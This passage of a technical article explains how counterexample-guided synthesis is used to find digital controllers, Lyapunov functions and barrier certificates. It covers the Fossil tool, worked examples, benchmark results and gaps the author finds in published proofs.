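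This method suits constants that follow a pattern as the word length changes. It is less clear how the method would find 334455, which needs 19 bits and has no obvious 8-bit counterpart. CEGIS(T) does not rely on such a pattern, because its theory solver works with the original specification.

Two years after CEGIS(T) appeared, *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) still described difficulty with constants that are missing from the problem statement as a well-known weakness of synthesis methods based on enumeration, SAT solvers or SMT solvers.

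## The CEGIS loop in digital controllers and neural certificates

Alessandro Abate and several co-authors have also used counterexample-guided synthesis to design controllers for machines and to prove that physical systems are stable or safe. Their tools use plain CEGIS rather than CEGIS(T), even though the main task is often to find the right constants.

### How these tools relate to CEGIS(T)

In 2017, a year before CEGIS(T) appeared, overlapping teams published three papers on digital controllers, one of which introduced a tool called DSSynth. A longer article, *Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* (Abate, Bessa and colleagues), followed in 2019. All five people who wrote the CEGIS(T) paper also co-wrote this article, but it does not cite CEGIS(T), and the CEGIS(T) paper tests no controllers.

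Later papers look for certificates, which are functions whose existence proves that a system has some property. Most of these papers do not cite CEGIS(T) either. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate, 2020) cites two of the controller papers as earlier uses of CEGIS, but not CEGIS(T). It is also missing from the references of *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020), *FOSSIL* (Abate, Ahmed, Edwards, Giacobbe and Peruffo, 2021), which presents a certificate tool, and *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), which describes the tool's second version.

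Two related papers do cite it. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) cites it in explaining that the loop's performance depends on how well the verifier and the learner (the paper's name for the synthesiser) exchange information. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) lists it among the references for the CEGIS loop. But in both papers the verifier returns concrete points, and no theory solver looks for constants.

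### Controllers with a fixed form

A digital controller measures a machine's state at regular intervals and decides how to act on it. The 2019 article considers linear systems, which follow the equation

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k

Here x_k is the list of numbers that describes the state at step k, u_k is the control signal, and the matrices A and B describe the machine. The controller always has the form u_k = −K x_k, so the synthesiser only has to find the constants in the matrix K. With the controller attached, the system becomes x_{k+1} = (A − BK) x_k.

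In the one-variable system x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, the state doubles at every step without a controller. With the controller u_k = −Kx_k, each step multiplies the state by 2 − K, so the state shrinks towards zero if K is between 1 and 3. For example, K = 1.5 halves the state at each step.

Besides this kind of stability, Abate and colleagues require the state to stay inside a given box around zero at every step. A stable system can still leave the box by swinging too far before it settles. The controller must also work with rounded numbers, because its hardware stores K and the measured state in a limited number of bits.

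Their loop has four stages:

1. **Propose K.** The synthesiser looks for a K that makes the system stable and keeps it inside the box for k steps from a single initial state. It uses CBMC, a tool that translates C programs into satisfiability problems.
2. **Check the corner states.** The initial states also form a box. The verifier tests all its corners, of which there are 2ⁿ for n variables. A corner that fails becomes a counterexample.
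3. **Bound the rounding errors.** The computer's model of the machine also contains rounded numbers. This stage replaces each number with an interval that contains the true value, then repeats the check.
4. **Check that k is large enough.** If the state spirals around zero, k must cover one full turn of the slowest rotation. If there is no rotation, the required number of steps is zero.

Testing the corners is enough in exact arithmetic because the system is linear. The path from any state in the initial box is a weighted average of the paths from the box's corners, so it stays inside the safe box if the corner paths do. But rounding is not linear, and the published proof does not account for it.

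The fourth stage has a more serious gap. For example, a controlled system in which each step replaces x with 0.9x + y and y with 0.8y is stable and does not rotate, so the required number of steps is zero. But if x and y both start at 0.5, x grows to 0.95, 1.255, 1.4495 and then about 1.56. If the safe range ends at 1.5, as in the article's tests, the system leaves it at the fourth step, and a shorter check would miss this. It is unclear whether this problem affected any of the reported controllers.

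DSSynth automates the whole procedure. The user supplies the model, the number format and the allowed range of control signals. The tool then writes a C program, runs the loop and returns the controller.

Abate and colleagues report 19 case studies, including cruise control, a satellite and a helicopter. With fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of bits after the binary point, the tool solved 17 of them in a median of 15.7 seconds. With floating-point arithmetic, it solved all 19 in a median of 17.8 seconds. The fixed-point mean was higher, at 225 seconds, because three cases took more than 1,000 seconds each.

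The team left out cases it could not solve in either format, so these figures are not success rates. The times are also favourable, because the test software tried several sampling intervals for each case and listed the fastest result.

CEGIS(T) would not easily simplify the synthesis here. After k steps, the state depends on products of up to k entries of K, and the controller rounds its calculations at every step. A theory solver would have to reason about these products and the rounding for every initial state at once.

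### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

When the loop is used to find a certificate, the unknown is a function that proves something about the system's behaviour. The system may already have a controller. In most of this work, the system changes continuously, and the model gives the rate of change of each variable, written x′ for a variable x.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at an equilibrium, a state in which nothing changes. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, give three conditions:

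- V is zero at the equilibrium.
- V is positive at every other state in the region of interest.
- V′, the rate at which V changes as the system moves, is negative at every other state in the region.

V acts like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. The energy keeps falling until the ball rests at the bottom.

A barrier certificate B proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state. It also has three conditions:

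- B is zero or negative at every initial state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B′ is negative wherever B is zero.

To become unsafe, the system would have to pass through a state where B is zero and then move to where B is positive, which the third condition rules out.

B′ must be strictly negative in that condition. Peruffo and colleagues also allow it to be zero, which is too weak. For example, a system might start at x = −1, increase x at a constant rate of 1, and become unsafe at x = 1. The function B = x³ meets the weaker conditions because B′ = 3x² is zero at x = 0, yet the system reaches the unsafe state. Peruffo and colleagues' training method rewards strictly negative values, so such a case is unlikely in practice, but the solver guarantees only that the weaker conditions hold.

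### Finding one constant

A small example shows how plain CEGIS finds a Lyapunov function. The system is

x′ = −x + 4y
y′ = −y

and the template is V = x² + cy², where c is an unknown positive constant. V is positive everywhere except the origin, so only the third condition remains. The rate of change is

V′ = 2x·x′ + 2cy·y′ = −2x² + 8xy − 2cy²

| Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) | V′ at that state | New requirement |
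|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | (1, 1) | 4 | c > 3 |
| c = 3.5 | (2, 1) | 1 | c > 4 |
| c = 5 | none | – | – |

The third candidate succeeds because V′ = −2(x − 2y)² − 2y², which is negative everywhere except the origin.

The second counterexample was lucky. A counterexample (a, 1) requires c to be greater than 4 − (a − 2)², and this bound reaches 4 only when a = 2. If the verifier kept returning points with other values of a, and the learner always chose a value just above the latest bound, the candidates could approach 4 forever.

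CEGIS(T) would instead ask for a value of c that works at all states. Rewriting the rate as

V′ = −2(x − 2y)² − 2(c − 4)y²

gives the answer directly, c > 4. But the theory solver would need to handle products such as xy and cy², which Fourier–Motzkin elimination cannot do.

*Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions* (2025) describes a similar direct approach, in which an SMT solver looks for all the coefficients of a polynomial template. If the solver proves the conditions unsatisfiable, no function of that form meets them.

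Ahmed and colleagues encountered a harder case, in which only an exact ratio of constants works:

x′ = −x − 1.5x²y³
y′ = −y³ + 0.5x³y²

For V = px² + qy², the rate of change V′ contains the term (q − 3p)x³y³. Far from the origin, this term can outgrow the others and make V′ positive, so q must be exactly 3p.

They first used Gurobi, a numerical optimisation program, as the learner. Its first candidate was about 1.071x² + 2.929y². After 99 counterexamples it had reached about 1.0007x² + 2.9993y², which was still wrong, and its limited numerical precision kept it from getting any further. With the SMT solver Z3 as the learner, the loop found x²/3 + y² in two rounds. Z3 works with exact fractions, so in this case plain CEGIS succeeded with a more precise learner and didn't need a theory solver.

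### Neural networks as templates

If a template has the wrong form, no choice of constants will make it work. Abate and colleagues therefore used neural networks, which can represent many different functions. In their tests, each neuron in a single-layer network squared a weighted sum of its inputs, and the network output a weighted sum of the results. Training adjusts the weights to meet the Lyapunov conditions at a finite set of sample states.

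In one example, the goal was to prove that the system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y is stable within a circle of radius 100. A network with two hidden neurons succeeded in the third round, after two counterexamples.

*FOSSIL* turned this research into a tool for both Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates. Peruffo and colleagues describe the loop in the work on barriers that preceded it:

1. The learner trains a network on the sample states.
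2. A translator converts the network into a formula that an SMT solver can read.
3. The verifier searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition. It leaves the condition on B′ until last because that one is the hardest to check.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the tool generates random points around it and moves them towards states where the violation is worse. The learner then trains on these points too.

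Like CEGIS(T), the fourth step gets more out of each failure, but it does so by adding examples, not by blocking skeletons.

The choice of solver affects what the tool can prove. Z3 gives exact answers but handles only polynomials. dReal also handles functions such as sines and exponentials, but may report false counterexamples. These don't invalidate the proof, because they only become extra training points. For Lyapunov functions, however, users of dReal must exclude a small region around the equilibrium, which weakens the result.

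Peruffo and colleagues also tested SOSTOOLS, an established numerical program, on their eight benchmarks. It produced candidate barrier certificates for five of them. Z3 verified one, found a counterexample to another and timed out on the other three. Their own method produced verified certificates for all eight.

### What Fossil 2.0 added

The first version of Fossil could prove only stability and safety. Fossil 2.0 added five more properties, such as reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states and then remaining near the goal. It also supports discrete-time systems and can train a controller and a certificate at the same time. In one example, it took 50 seconds to find a linear controller for an inverted pendulum and a two-part certificate that the pendulum would safely reach a small target region and stay near it.

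The new version can also use cvc5, but only to verify candidates, not to synthesise them.

Edwards and colleagues ran each benchmark ten times, starting from different random weights. On one barrier benchmark, the success rate rose from 10% with the first version to 100% with the second, and the average time of successful runs fell from 100 seconds to 7. On another barrier benchmark, the success rate rose from 50% to 100%. On the two Lyapunov benchmarks, only the speed improved, since the first version already succeeded in at least 90% of runs.

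On a broader set of 17 benchmarks, Fossil 2.0 succeeded in at least 90% of runs on all but one. The exception was a safety problem with eight variables, where it succeeded in 70% of runs and took 124 seconds on average, of which training took only 32. The network's activations were all linear, so the certificate was a linear function, but verifying it in eight dimensions still took a long time.

Verification took more than half of the average time on 16 of the 17 benchmarks. On one problem with three variables, training took 0.03 seconds of an average total of 42 seconds.

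A verified certificate is a proof about the mathematical model, not the physical machine. Fossil's models use real numbers, so the proof does not cover the rounding errors that the work on digital controllers accounted for.

The loop may also run forever, because real-valued weights give it infinitely many candidates. If the system is unstable, no valid Lyapunov function exists. Edwards and colleagues therefore limited their tests to 25 rounds, or 100 for two of the properties. Reaching the limit does not prove that a system is unsafe or unstable.

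### The limits of verification

SMT solving still limits the size of the systems that Fossil can handle. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2026) present no new experiments in *Fossil 2.0*, a journal article about version 2.1, and say their results cover systems with up to eight variables. They plan to adopt newer methods for verifying neural networks and to support stochastic systems.

*Neural Abstractions* uses the loop differently but faces the same obstacle. Abate and colleagues train a network to approximate a complicated system, and an SMT solver proves a bound on the network's error. Another program then checks whether the simpler system defined by the network is safe, allowing for that error. If it is, so is the original system.

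This method verified two systems that the established tool Flow\* could not handle, because their equations contain points where the rate of change becomes infinitely steep. But on a jet engine model that both methods verified, it took 215 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for Flow\*. The SMT check was the slowest part, and the experiments covered only systems with few variables.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) connects certificates like Fossil's, which are verified once in advance, with research on how to monitor systems and enforce safety while they run.
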